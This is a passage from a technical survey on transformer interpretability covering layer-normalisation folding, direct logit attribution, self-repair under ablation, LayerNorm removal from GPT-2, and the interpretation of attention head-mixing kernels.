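The learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ of layer normalisation are fixed after training. Subtracting the mean of a vector $x$ is a fixed operation too, the same as multiplying by the matrix $P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}J$, where every entry of $J$ is 1. If the layer then applies a matrix $W$, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of $x$, the result is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)\,W = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\;x\,\big(P\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + \beta W$$

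The bracket contains only fixed numbers, so researchers can compute it once and treat it as the layer's weights, with $\beta W$ as an ordinary bias. This step is called folding. The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ can't be folded because it depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues note that batch normalisation, an older method that uses fixed averages once training is over, would fold completely.

With tildes for folded matrices and the bias terms left out, a head in a pre-norm model computes

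$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{x_i \widetilde W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\; x_j \widetilde W_{OV}$$

The divisor $\sigma_i$ is the same for every logit in a row, so it makes the attention map sharper or flatter without changing which word gets the most attention. The divisor $\sigma_j$ belongs to the word that the head attends to, so it can change the order of the logits. It also scales that word's contribution to the head's output.

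Standard deviations are positive, so dividing by them cannot change whether a head's folded matrices raise a word's own score (copying) or lower it (suppression). But it can change the eigenvalue score. For example, the earlier head with a perfect copying score of +1 changes the scores of (cat, dog) by (4, 3) after "cat" and by (−2, −1) after "dog". If the vector for "dog" has half the standard deviation of the vector for "cat", normalisation doubles the second row relative to the first, to (−4, −2). The eigenvalues become $1 \pm 1.7i$ and the score drops to 0.5.

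Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem in a model's first layer by normalising every token's embedding in advance. The inputs to later layers are sums that differ from text to text, so they can't be normalised in advance. Paths through different layers are also divided by different amounts, which makes their strengths hard to compare.

### Attention weights and vector sizes

A vector's length affects how to read an attention map even before normalisation is considered. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding vector, measured after applying the value and output matrices. Commas, full stops and the markers that separate passages had large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. For the separator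 markers, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words in this way. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the attention weights hardly depended on frequency. An attention map alone would show neither effect.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation to everything in an attention layer. They measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions and how much from the position itself:

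| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions, BERT | Share from other positions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector sizes | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual stream, which carries forward a much larger vector than the heads add. The last step of the drop must come from the mean subtraction and the gain, which can be folded into the weights, because the division by $\sigma$ scales both shares of a position's vector by the same factor. BERT and RoBERTa normalise after the addition, so these percentages do not carry over to pre-norm models.

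### A head's direct effect on the prediction

A head can change the prediction through later layers, or directly, by writing a vector that raises or lowers a token's score. To measure the direct effect, researchers use the fact that the final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the token's embedding and the output $c$ of every component. If $S$ is the final divisor and $u_t$ is the folded column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, the token's score is, apart from a constant,

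$$\frac{r \cdot u_t}{S} = \sum_{c} \frac{c \cdot u_t}{S}$$

The usual method, direct logit attribution, records $S$ on the unmodified text and holds it fixed, so that the score splits exactly into one term per component.

Removing a head changes $r$, however, and so changes $S$. Suppose the final stream has four numbers, the model uses RMSNorm, and the correct token's score is five times the first number after normalisation:

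| Component | Output | Direct effect with $S = 5$ | Effect after head A is gone, $S = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 0, 0, −2) | 4 | |
| Head B | (3, 1, 0, 3) | 3 | 3.75 |
| Everything else | (1, 3, 4, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Total | (8, 4, 4, 2) | 8 | 5 |

Without head A, the stream is (4, 4, 4, 4), and its root mean square falls from 5 to 4. Head A's direct effect is 4, so we would expect the score to fall from 8 to 4, but it falls only to 5. Head B seems to have become 25% stronger, although it writes the same vector as before.

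Removing head A raises the score of a competing token, which is five times the second number, from 4 to 5, although head A wrote nothing towards that token. The two tokens end up with equal scores, just as they would with the divisor held at 5. A changed divisor multiplies every score by the same factor, so by itself it can make the model more or less confident but can't change which token scores highest. If head A had pointed against the rest of the stream, removing it would have lengthened the stream and reduced the other heads' effects.

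### Self-repair after ablation

When researchers remove a head, the correct token's score often falls by less than the head's direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation when they removed whole attention layers. Some of it comes from later components, such as copy-suppressing heads, which then have less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the final normalisation also contributes.

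If nothing after the head responds except the divisor, which changes from $S$ to $S'$, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the example, this is $0.25 \times 8 - 1.25 \times 4 = -3$. The first term, the repair, grows with the correct token's whole score. That score is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a small change in the divisor matters. With a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, a token's lead of 10 over another grows by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda count a direct effect above 1 as large.

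They tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zeros. They suggest that a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, particularly when many components support the same token.

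Replacing a head's output with zeros can therefore raise the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. This sometimes happened with one head in the last layer, where only the normalisation could compensate. In the formula, a score of 15, a direct effect of 1 and a ratio of 1.1 give a new score of (15 − 1) × 1.1 = 15.4, a rise of 0.4.

The best-known number from this work, 30%, is the average repair due to normalisation as a fraction of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. Without the cap, a few tokens with tiny direct effects would dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe the figure as the share of self-repair that normalisation explains, which is a different quantity. They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement, and recommend freezing the normalisation during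 ablations or avoiding zero ablation.

Freezing the layer-normalisation scale isolates a head's contribution at the scale the model actually used. Ablating the head also shifts that scale, so the measured outcome includes the effect of the shift.

### Interference between parts of the stream

Normalisation before a layer can also disturb where a head attends. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) argues that this can happen because unrelated pieces of information share one divisor. Suppose one part of the stream, with length 3, encodes a word's position, and another part at right angles to it, with length 4, encodes the word itself. The whole vector has length 5, so division leaves the position part with length 0.6. If a different word's part has length 6, the position part shrinks to 0.45. A head that reads only positions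 then gets a weaker signal, although the word is irrelevant to it. Preventing this requires each kind of information to have a constant length and lie at right angles to the others.

A change in the query's length multiplies all the logits in its row by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Changes in the keys' lengths can alter that order. Suppose the two highest logits are 40 and 37, so the first word gets 95% of the weight. If its key becomes 5% shorter and the other key 5% longer, the logits become 38 and 38.9, and the head attends mostly to the wrong word. Menary and colleagues call this "circuit collapse".

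They measured how easily attention switches to a different token in small models trained to add numbers. With 11% noise in the vectors' lengths, 1% of the concentrated attention patterns switched. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5% noise. A switched pattern does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. But when the noise affected all layers at once and included the values, a level of only 1% cut accuracy by about 10%, mainly through heads with spread-out attention.

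The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues did not observe real interference. In the trained model, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, so training seems to limit the problem. Moving the normalisation to the queries, keys and values removes the restriction in theory, but on sums harder than those in training, that design got 46.8% of tokens right, compared with 66.7% for pre-norm.

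### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

A more drastic remedy is to remove normalisation from the model. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over some sample texts, so that the whole operation folds into the weights. Freezing $\sigma$ in direct logit attribution keeps each token's actual divisor, whereas using one constant for all tokens changes the model. Making this change in every layer at once damaged GPT-2 Small beyond recovery.

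Heimersheim successfully removed the normalisation in small steps, switching it off one layer at a time and letting the model adjust in between. The path to the queries and keys was treated separately from the path to the values, which is more sensitive. The first token temporarily needed its own scaling constant because its vector is much larger. After about 500 million tokens of training, the loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that was trained the same way but kept its normalisation. On another dataset the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim equates to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

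Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps $\sigma$ similar across positions. The losses on OpenWebText, the collection they used for fine-tuning, are:

| Model | Fine-tuned, with normalisation | Fine-tuned, without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
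| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The models without normalisation are also more fragile on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, which contains control characters and other tokens missing from OpenWebText, the XL model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, though its median was 1.09. A handful of sequences caused nearly all of that high mean. With the unfamiliar tokens filtered out, the model's loss was 2.399, close to the original model's 2.374.

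Removing layer normalisation made direct logit attribution exact. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's effect on the correct token's score with the normalisation divisor frozen, then compared it with the change in score when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. Without normalisation the difference was zero, as it must be when the score is a linear function of the stream. The 49% figure is for the scores of single tokens. The error may be different for the gap between two tokens' scores, because part of the effect of changing the divisor is the same for all tokens.

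Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation in one text with the corresponding activation from another. On 480 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind, it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation, although researchers had widely blamed normalisation for its errors. The errors probably come from other non-linear steps, such as softmax and the feedforward layers.

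### Behaviour that depended on the divisor

Models without layer normalisation also behave differently from ordinary ones. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalisation it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so attention sinks do not depend mainly on the vector's great length.

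The model also became overconfident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. One cause is the loss of "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward layer. These neurons have large output weights but affect all token scores almost equally, so they act mainly through the divisor. In the four-number example, suppose a neuron lengthened the stream until $S$ rose from 5 to 10, without writing towards either token. The scores would halve from 8 and 4 to 4 and 2, and the odds in favour of the first token would drop from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

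Replacing the outputs of three such neurons with averages, Baroni and colleagues found that the original model's loss changed noticeably but the loss of the model without normalisation did not. Ordinary fine-tuning had also weakened these neurons, and the increase in overconfidence seemed too large for the neurons alone to explain.

Freezing the divisor $S$ hides the function of the neuron in the example, because the neuron's direct effect on both tokens is then zero. A head that worked the same way would look equally useless, so a small direct effect does not prove that a head has no influence on the prediction.

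### Follow-up work in 2026

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why the last normalisation is the hardest to remove. Doubling the final stream has no effect while that normalisation is in place, but once it is removed, a model can reduce its loss just by making its scores larger. If the correct token scores 2 and the only other candidate scores 1, the correct token's probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, though the model has learned nothing new about the text. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that gradient descent increases the stream's length whenever the correct token has the highest score.

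This pressure may be another reason for the overconfidence in GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues' penalty evens out $\sigma$ between positions but doesn't hold its average constant. Kanavalau and colleagues instead penalised departures from a fixed target, which largely stopped the growth.

Normalisation can also be removed during the original training, by fading it out gradually in all the chosen layers together. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, removing every normalisation except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%. The version that keeps the final normalisation trains more reliably. Reading its QK and OV matrices no longer requires a text-dependent divisor, but calculating its heads' direct effects on the output still does.

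In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removes normalisation to prove statements about a model's behaviour. The starting model was the size of GPT-2 Small and used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalisation layers raised its loss by only 0.0087, from 3.197 to 3.206, although a plain GPT-2 trained the same way reached a lower loss of 3.134.

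Once the final division is gone, a short formula gives the largest disturbance that a prediction can withstand. If the correct token $y$ leads a rival $t$ by $m$, no rival can overtake it as long as each number in the final stream changes by less than

$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y}\frac{m_{y,t}}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Somani replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs and built a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. An automated solver confirmed that it chose correctly on all 1,280 test prompts and that small disturbances could not change the answer. The proof covers this constructed circuit and not the heads that training had produced.

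### Separating position from content

Removing normalisation changes the model. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, leaves GPT-2 Small as it is and approximates the divisor in the first layer, where each input is the sum of a token vector $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. The aim is to find out how much of a head's attention depends on where a word is and how much on which word it is. After folding, the key at position $i$ is

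$$k_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W_K}{\lVert e_i + p_i\rVert}$$

The numerator splits into two parts, but the denominator mixes them. Gibson fixes the current position $n$ and uses a different denominator for each part:

$$k_i \approx \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\;\frac{(e_i + p_n)\,W_K}{\lVert e_i + p_n\rVert}}_{\text{content}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\;\frac{(p_i - p_n)\,W_K}{\sqrt{\lVert p_i\rVert^2 + C^2}}}_{\text{position}}$$

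where $C$ is a typical length for a token vector. The approximation works because token and position vectors are almost at right angles and the length of the position vectors changes slowly. For a given position, the true denominator varies by about 20% from one token to another, so the second denominator is fairly crude. But its numerator is close to zero for nearby words, which get most of the attention in most first-layer heads.

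Softmax turns a sum of logits into a product of weights, so the attention map becomes

$$A_{ni} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i \times \text{content}_i}{\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_j \times \text{content}_j}$$

The weights $\text{pos}_i$ sum to 1 and form what Gibson calls a positional kernel, the attention the head would give each position if all the words were the same. If the positional weights of three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their content factors are 1, 4 and 1, the attention weights are 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. A positional kernel describes how one head weights different distances and is unrelated to a head kernel.

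Gibson checked the approximation on 100 texts for six first-layer heads. It typically put about 5% of the total attention on the wrong positions. These six heads have weights that decline slowly with distance. The other first-layer heads either attend mainly to nearby words or spread their attention almost evenly.

Because these six heads average over similar stretches of text, Gibson could combine them into one weighted summary of the preceding words and calculate which neurons respond to it. One neuron separates British from American English; "favour" and "centre" push it one way, and "favor" and "center" push it the other. The calculation needs the weights and a single sample text, which supplies typical values for the softmax denominators. Across 1,000 other texts, the predicted and actual contributions to such neurons had a median correlation of 0.95. The predictions were less accurate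 for texts with unusual proportions of common words, such as the Bible.

The method relies on position vectors that the model adds to the token vectors. Many newer models rotate their queries and keys instead. A head in such a model could attend more to one word at even positions and more to another at odd ones, and then no single positional kernel would describe it.

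## How far is a kernel evidence of what a head computes?

A head kernel's four numbers can be read directly from the trained model, without folding in gains or approximating a divisor, but they are harder to interpret. A value near zero may mean that mixing was not useful, or only that the value started at zero and stayed there. Even a value that clearly changed during training describes how two attention maps combine, not what either map contains.

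### Is the identity pattern learned or left over?

Golovneva and colleagues tried three starting points for their kernels: zeros, 0.3 everywhere, and the identity, which makes a new model behave like a plain Transformer. The identity gave the best results. Average perplexity was 0.02 worse from zeros and 0.08 worse from 0.3. (The text has "reduce" where it must mean "increase", since lower perplexity is better.)

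The smaller gap is no larger than the difference between the two runs of differential attention. The larger gap may have little to do with head kernels. If all 66 cells of a key-query kernel start at 0.3, each new logit starts at about 20 times the average of the logits around it, which blurs the attention map badly.

When a head kernel starts as the identity, its off-diagonal values are exactly zero before any training. The two halves of the identity-with-scaling pattern therefore have different standing. A diagonal value of 1.5 has moved, but an off-diagonal value of 0.02 is almost where it began. These invented rows show why the start matters:

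| Row at the start | Row after training | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.02) | Strengthened the head; the lack of mixing may be left over |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (1.5, 0.02) | Strengthened the head and removed the mixing |
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | Introduced subtraction |

A result like the second row would be good evidence that separate heads are better, although weight decay could also slowly shrink a weight that the model doesn't use. We don't know whether this result occurs, because the comparison of starting points covers perplexity but not the kernels.

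Contrast is safer to interpret because none of the three initialisations contains a negative number, so training must have produced every negative weight. But in a model with per-head normalisation, even a diagonal value near 1 may be left over from initialisation, because the gradient has no component that changes a row's size.

### Dense tables in Talking-Heads Attention

In *Talking-Heads Attention*, Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020) found almost the opposite pattern. They trained a 12-layer BERT with 12 heads per layer, using one 12 × 12 table to mix the logits and another to mix the maps after the softmax. The diagonal values were not noticeably larger than the others in either table, or in the product of the two. They took this as a sign that the heads exchange a lot of information.

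However, they don't report the starting values of these tables. They give starting values only for a variant that computes extra mixing weights from the text, and that variant trained well only when the matrices generating those weights started with small values. If the fixed tables started with random numbers, their density could be left over from the start of training, like the zeros in an identity kernel.

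A random start also makes the diagonal arbitrary. "Head 1" refers to a set of query and key weights and to a separate set of value weights, and only the table links the two. A kernel with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) applies head 2's map to head 1's values and head 1's map to head 2's. Swapping the names of the value heads turns this kernel into the identity without changing any prediction. An identity start avoids this problem by tying each map to its own values from the beginning. Renaming can't fully explain the BERT tables, though, because no reordering makes them sparse.

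Shazeer and colleagues also argue that much simpler tables could not replace the ones they found, because the determinants are above $10^{-9}$ in absolute value and the smallest eigenvalues are above $10^{-3}$. This is weak evidence. A 12 × 12 table has a determinant of about $10^{-9}$ even if all its eigenvalues are only 0.18 in absolute value. Eigenvalues also don't measure how closely a simpler table can match the original. The table with rows (0.1, 10) and (0, 0.1) has two eigenvalues of 0.1, yet a table of rank 1 can match it to within about 0.001.

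The tables as a whole help the model. With 24 heads, they lowered the logarithm of perplexity from 1.669 to 1.624 in T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. Mixing only the logits gave 1.652, and mixing only the maps gave 1.636. These results don't show which entries in the tables matter.

### A diagonal start that training partly erased

*Knocking-Heads Attention* provides an example in which the initial form of the matrices is known. One square matrix transforms the value vectors of every head in a layer, and two others do the same for the queries and keys. All three are initialised as diagonal matrices, and initialising them randomly led to a much higher loss.

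Initialising a matrix as diagonal doesn't guarantee that it stays diagonal during training. After training, the query and key matrices kept high diagonal values for some features and lost them for others, and the value matrices had low diagonal values across layers.

Of the three matrices, the value matrix also lowered the loss the most on its own, from 1.856 to 1.839. The query matrix alone lowered it to 1.849, and the key matrix alone to 1.848. The diagonal survived best where the matrix lowered the loss least, as we would expect if the diagonal were partly left over.

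These matrices, however, mix features within each head's value vector, so they are not head kernels. An off-diagonal value here might add feature 3 of a head's value vector to feature 7 of the same vector, whereas in a head kernel it adds one head's map to another's. No information passes between the heads, even though they share the matrix. The paper nevertheless describes low diagonal values as a sign of interaction between heads.

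The linear version of the matrix also merges into the ordinary weights after training, so its density may not mean much. Multiplying every head's value weights by an invertible matrix, and the shared matrix by its inverse, gives the same model with a different diagonal. The published charts set negative values to zero, so they can't show contrast. The finding that carries over to head kernels is that training can move a table far from a diagonal start when that lowers the loss.

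### The visible tables of the Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, put mixing tables into a model to make it easier to interpret. They trained the model, which has six layers, six heads and about 23 million parameters, on school materials. They divide the residual stream into six slices, one per head. In each layer, a 6 × 6 table mixes the slices to form the heads' values, and a second table mixes the heads' outputs. Using these tables instead of unrestricted matrices raised the loss from 2.42 to 2.48.

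The weights are close to 1 in the early layers and reach about 3.5 in the last. Head 0 has strong connections in both tables, so Kerce and Fox call it a hub. They call positive weights excitatory and negative ones inhibitory.

Neither table mixes attention maps by itself, but the two together do. Let $V_{hj}$ be the weight of slice $j$ in head $h$'s values, and $O_{ih}$ the weight of head $h$'s output in slice $i$. The map that carries information from slice $j$ to slice $i$ is

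$$A^{j\to i} = \sum_{h=1}^{6} O_{ih}\,V_{hj}\,A^h$$

Each head's map is therefore multiplied by the product of two weights, $O_{ih}V_{hj}$. If $O_{ih}$ is −2 and $V_{hj}$ is −1.5, the product is +3, so two "inhibitory" weights together give the map a positive sign. Reversing the signs of a head's whole row in $V$ and its whole column in $O$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the sign of a single weight is arbitrary. Finding contrast requires comparing the products for different heads between the same two slices.

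Kerce and Fox use the tables to explain why the model is fairly robust to artificially sharpened attention. Multiplying the logits by 16 raised its loss by 16%, compared with 20% for unrestricted mixing and 27% for no mixing. They suggest that heads can compensate for one another's errors through the tables, but they didn't test this by altering the tables. They also don't report the starting values or repeated runs. If the weights started near 1, the early layers may simply have changed least.

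### Can we recover one head's contribution from the sum?

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that the contributions of separate heads cannot be recovered once a layer has added them together. If two heads together add 5 to a number in the residual stream, their contributions could be 2 and 3, or 7 and −2. In BERT-Base, which has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, recovering one head's contribution would require $11 \times 64 = 704$ more numbers per token, or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens. A feedforward layer can't supply them, because it receives only the sum.

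The argument assumes that the observer has only the summed output, doesn't know what the other heads contributed, and uses a linear method. Cirrincione leaves open whether a non-linear method could do better.

Knowing the output weights also helps an observer separate the heads' contributions to the sum. Each of the 12 heads in a BERT-Base layer can write in only 64 directions, which gives 768 in total, the same as the size of the residual stream. For almost any output weights, all these directions are independent, so there is only one way to split the sum. For example, if head 1 can write only multiples of (1, 0) and head 2 only multiples of (1, 1), a sum of (5, 3) must consist of (2, 0) from head 1 and (3, 3) from head 2.

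Cirrincione acknowledges in a remark that the head outputs can generally be recovered from their sum, and says that what is lost is a canonical assignment to heads. But the theorem states that no later linear map can recover them. That is too strong, since inverting the output matrix is a linear operation. The proof requires two different head outputs that give the same contribution, which is impossible when the output weights have full rank.

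The argument is stronger for the residual stream as a whole. After two layers, 24 heads have written 1,536 dimensions of output into 768 numbers, so even someone who knew all the weights could not uniquely recover each head's output from the sum. Later layers receive only this sum. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording each head's output before the model adds it to the stream, as they do for direct logit attribution.

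Multiplying a head's value weights by any invertible matrix, and its output weights by the inverse, leaves the head's contribution unchanged. In the same paper's numerical test, which used random weights of BERT's size, the output changed by only about 2 parts in $10^{15}$, which is rounding error. The rescaling that makes kernel magnitude ambiguous is the simplest case. Single value dimensions are therefore no more meaningful than the size of a kernel row, but the OV matrix, the product of both sets of weights, doesn't change.

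The ratio between the weights in a kernel row is much better defined. Without per-head normalisation, a mixed pair applies one combination of the two OV matrices to each map. In Golovneva and colleagues' main model, each OV matrix has rank 96, while a combination of the two generally has rank 192. The only combinations of rank 96 are then multiples of the original two matrices. This determines the kernel except for the size and sign of each row and the order of the rows. A pair with a contrastive kernel therefore cannot be rewritten as an unmixed pair unless the heads share their values.

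### One kernel, several possible functions

Knowing how two maps combine is still not enough to tell what the head does. For example, a first row of (1, −0.5) subtracts half of head 2's map from head 1's. If head 2 usually attends to the first token as an attention sink, the subtraction removes idle weight from head 1. If head 2 attends to earlier copies of the current word, the same row lowers head 1's weight on those copies.

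A partner's role can also change with the text. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, studied induction heads, which continue repeated passages. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 Small put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token. On repeated random sequences, their attention to the matching continuation reached 84% to 93%. If one of these heads were the second member of a contrastive pair, a researcher who looked only at ordinary text would conclude that the kernel subtracts a sink.

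### Running a model on part of its table

*Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) tests whether mixing matters by removing it from a trained model. The model has no ordinary query and key weights. Instead, a separate network generates a large matrix from each input. The matrix has one block for every pair of the eight heads, and these blocks determine the logits. The test sets either the off-diagonal or the diagonal blocks to zero and runs the model without further training.

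The table shows how far generated images are from real ones by one measure; lower is better. "Top 50" covers only the 50 images the model rated most likely.

| Generator network and score | Full matrix | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, average | 250 | 248 | 246 |
| One layer, top 50 | 78 | 103 | 97 |
| Nine layers, average | 230 | 240 | 241 |
| Nine layers, top 50 | 59 | 113 | 127 |

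The test covered two image datasets and two text datasets, with generators of five depths. The full matrix had the best top-50 score in all 20 combinations, but in eight of them at least one of the reduced versions had a better average score. The paper concludes that the off-diagonal part alone is significantly worse than the diagonal part alone, but the one-layer results show that this isn't true in every setting.

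There is a more basic problem with treating this as a test of mixing between heads. The model adds up all the blocks in a row before using them:

$$m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{8} M_{ij}, \qquad S_i = \frac{X_i\, m_i\, X_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is a block, $X_i$ is head $i$'s slice of the input and $S_i$ contains that head's logits. The formula does not connect block $M_{ij}$ to head $j$, and exchanging $M_{11}$ with $M_{12}$ would change nothing. "Diagonal only" keeps one of eight terms and "off-diagonal only" keeps the other seven. The damage shows, as expected, that the trained model depends on the whole sum.

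The same test would be more informative for a head kernel, where $w_{12}$ multiplies a different head's map, but it would need a control. Changing a row from (1, −0.5) to (1, 0) removes the subtraction but also doubles the row's sum, which doubles the part that all the tokens' values share. A researcher could instead keep the −0.5 and shuffle head 2's weights among the tokens that the mask allows. The row's sum would stay the same, but the subtraction would no longer depend on which tokens head 2 attends to. If predictions hardly changed, the subtraction would mainly have served to reduce the shared part.

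### Eigenvalues can miss mixing

Summarising a head kernel by its eigenvalues can miss contrast completely. The kernel with rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues of 1 and 1, like the identity. The kernel with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, the same as two unmixed heads scaled by those numbers.

The errors can become very large over several layers. Li examined how long differences between positions survive repeated mixing by attention. The calculation averages the maps of all the heads in each layer, then multiplies the averages from successive layers. The causal mask makes each map triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are the attention weights from each token to itself. One eigenvalue is always 1, since the first token can attend only to itself. The usual estimate multiplies together the largest remaining eigenvalue from each layer.

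Suppose that each of four tokens attends only to the one before it, and the first to itself. The differences between positions then take three layers to disappear. The fourth position holds information from the third token after one layer, from the second after two, and from the first after three, when all four positions hold the same information. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate wrongly gives one layer instead of three.

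Li compared the estimate with the differences that actually remained in three language models:

| Model | Layers | Remaining difference | Eigenvalue estimate | Ratio | Ratio with shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{7}$ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{6}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
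| Llama 3 8B | 32 | $9.7 \times 10^{-22}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-33}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The last column comes from maps whose weights Li shuffled within each row. The estimate is nearly right for GPT-2 Small's shuffled maps, which suggests that training causes it to fail on the real ones. But it is about 17 million times too high for the shuffled maps of Llama, the largest model. For Llama, the estimate is therefore unreliable even without learned patterns, and training changes the direction of the error.

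The calculation leaves out the OV matrices, the feedforward layers and the residual stream, which preserves differences much better. With a simple allowance for the residual stream, 0.41 of the difference remained after GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, but the estimate was still about 300 times too low. Li calls the estimate a heuristic, not a bound. The result means it isn't safe to predict the combined effect of kernels or maps by reading them one layer at a time and multiplying their eigenvalues. It doesn't undermine the eigenvalue score for copying, which summarises a single OV matrix.

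### What a claim about a kernel needs

Each of the following checks catches a different mistake:

| Check | Mistake it catches | What Golovneva and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Several random seeds | Treating an accident of one run as typical | Perplexity from two runs, but no comparison of their kernels |
| Several initialisations | Treating a starting value as something learned | Perplexity from three starts, but not the kernels they produced |
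| Random baseline | Treating chance, or a result the design forces, as a discovery | None |
| Ablation of off-diagonal weights | Assuming that a visible weight affects predictions | Only the addition or removal of a whole type of kernel |
| Behaviour on real text | Naming a function from the kernel's arithmetic alone | One attention map for a key-query kernel, none for a head kernel |

They found that key-query kernels of different sizes develop similar patterns. Each size required a new model, so this partly makes up for the missing comparison between seeds, but it doesn't help with the head kernels. Heads are also numbered and paired arbitrarily in each run, so matching kernels one by one across runs would make little sense. It would be better to compare aggregate measures, such as the share of contrastive rows in each layer.

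Li gives two examples of what a random baseline can reveal. The first involves the Kreiss constant, which measures how far repeated mixing can temporarily amplify differences. For maps over 128 tokens, it was always $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, for both trained and random maps, because the mask alone determines it. In the second example, after the mask's contribution was removed, one head that attends to the previous token scored 9.6, only slightly above the 9.1 for the same head's shuffled maps.

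A count of signs in head kernels needs a baseline. If training pushed the off-diagonal values away from zero at random, about half would be negative. The 24 individual kernels that Golovneva and colleagues show have 48 rows in total, so about 24 rows would have opposite signs by chance. To call contrast common, we would need either clearly more negative values than that or a minimum size below which values aren't counted.

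Checking seeds and initialisations requires training more models, each on 105 billion tokens for the main design. The ablation, the shuffled maps and the tests on real text can be run on an existing model.
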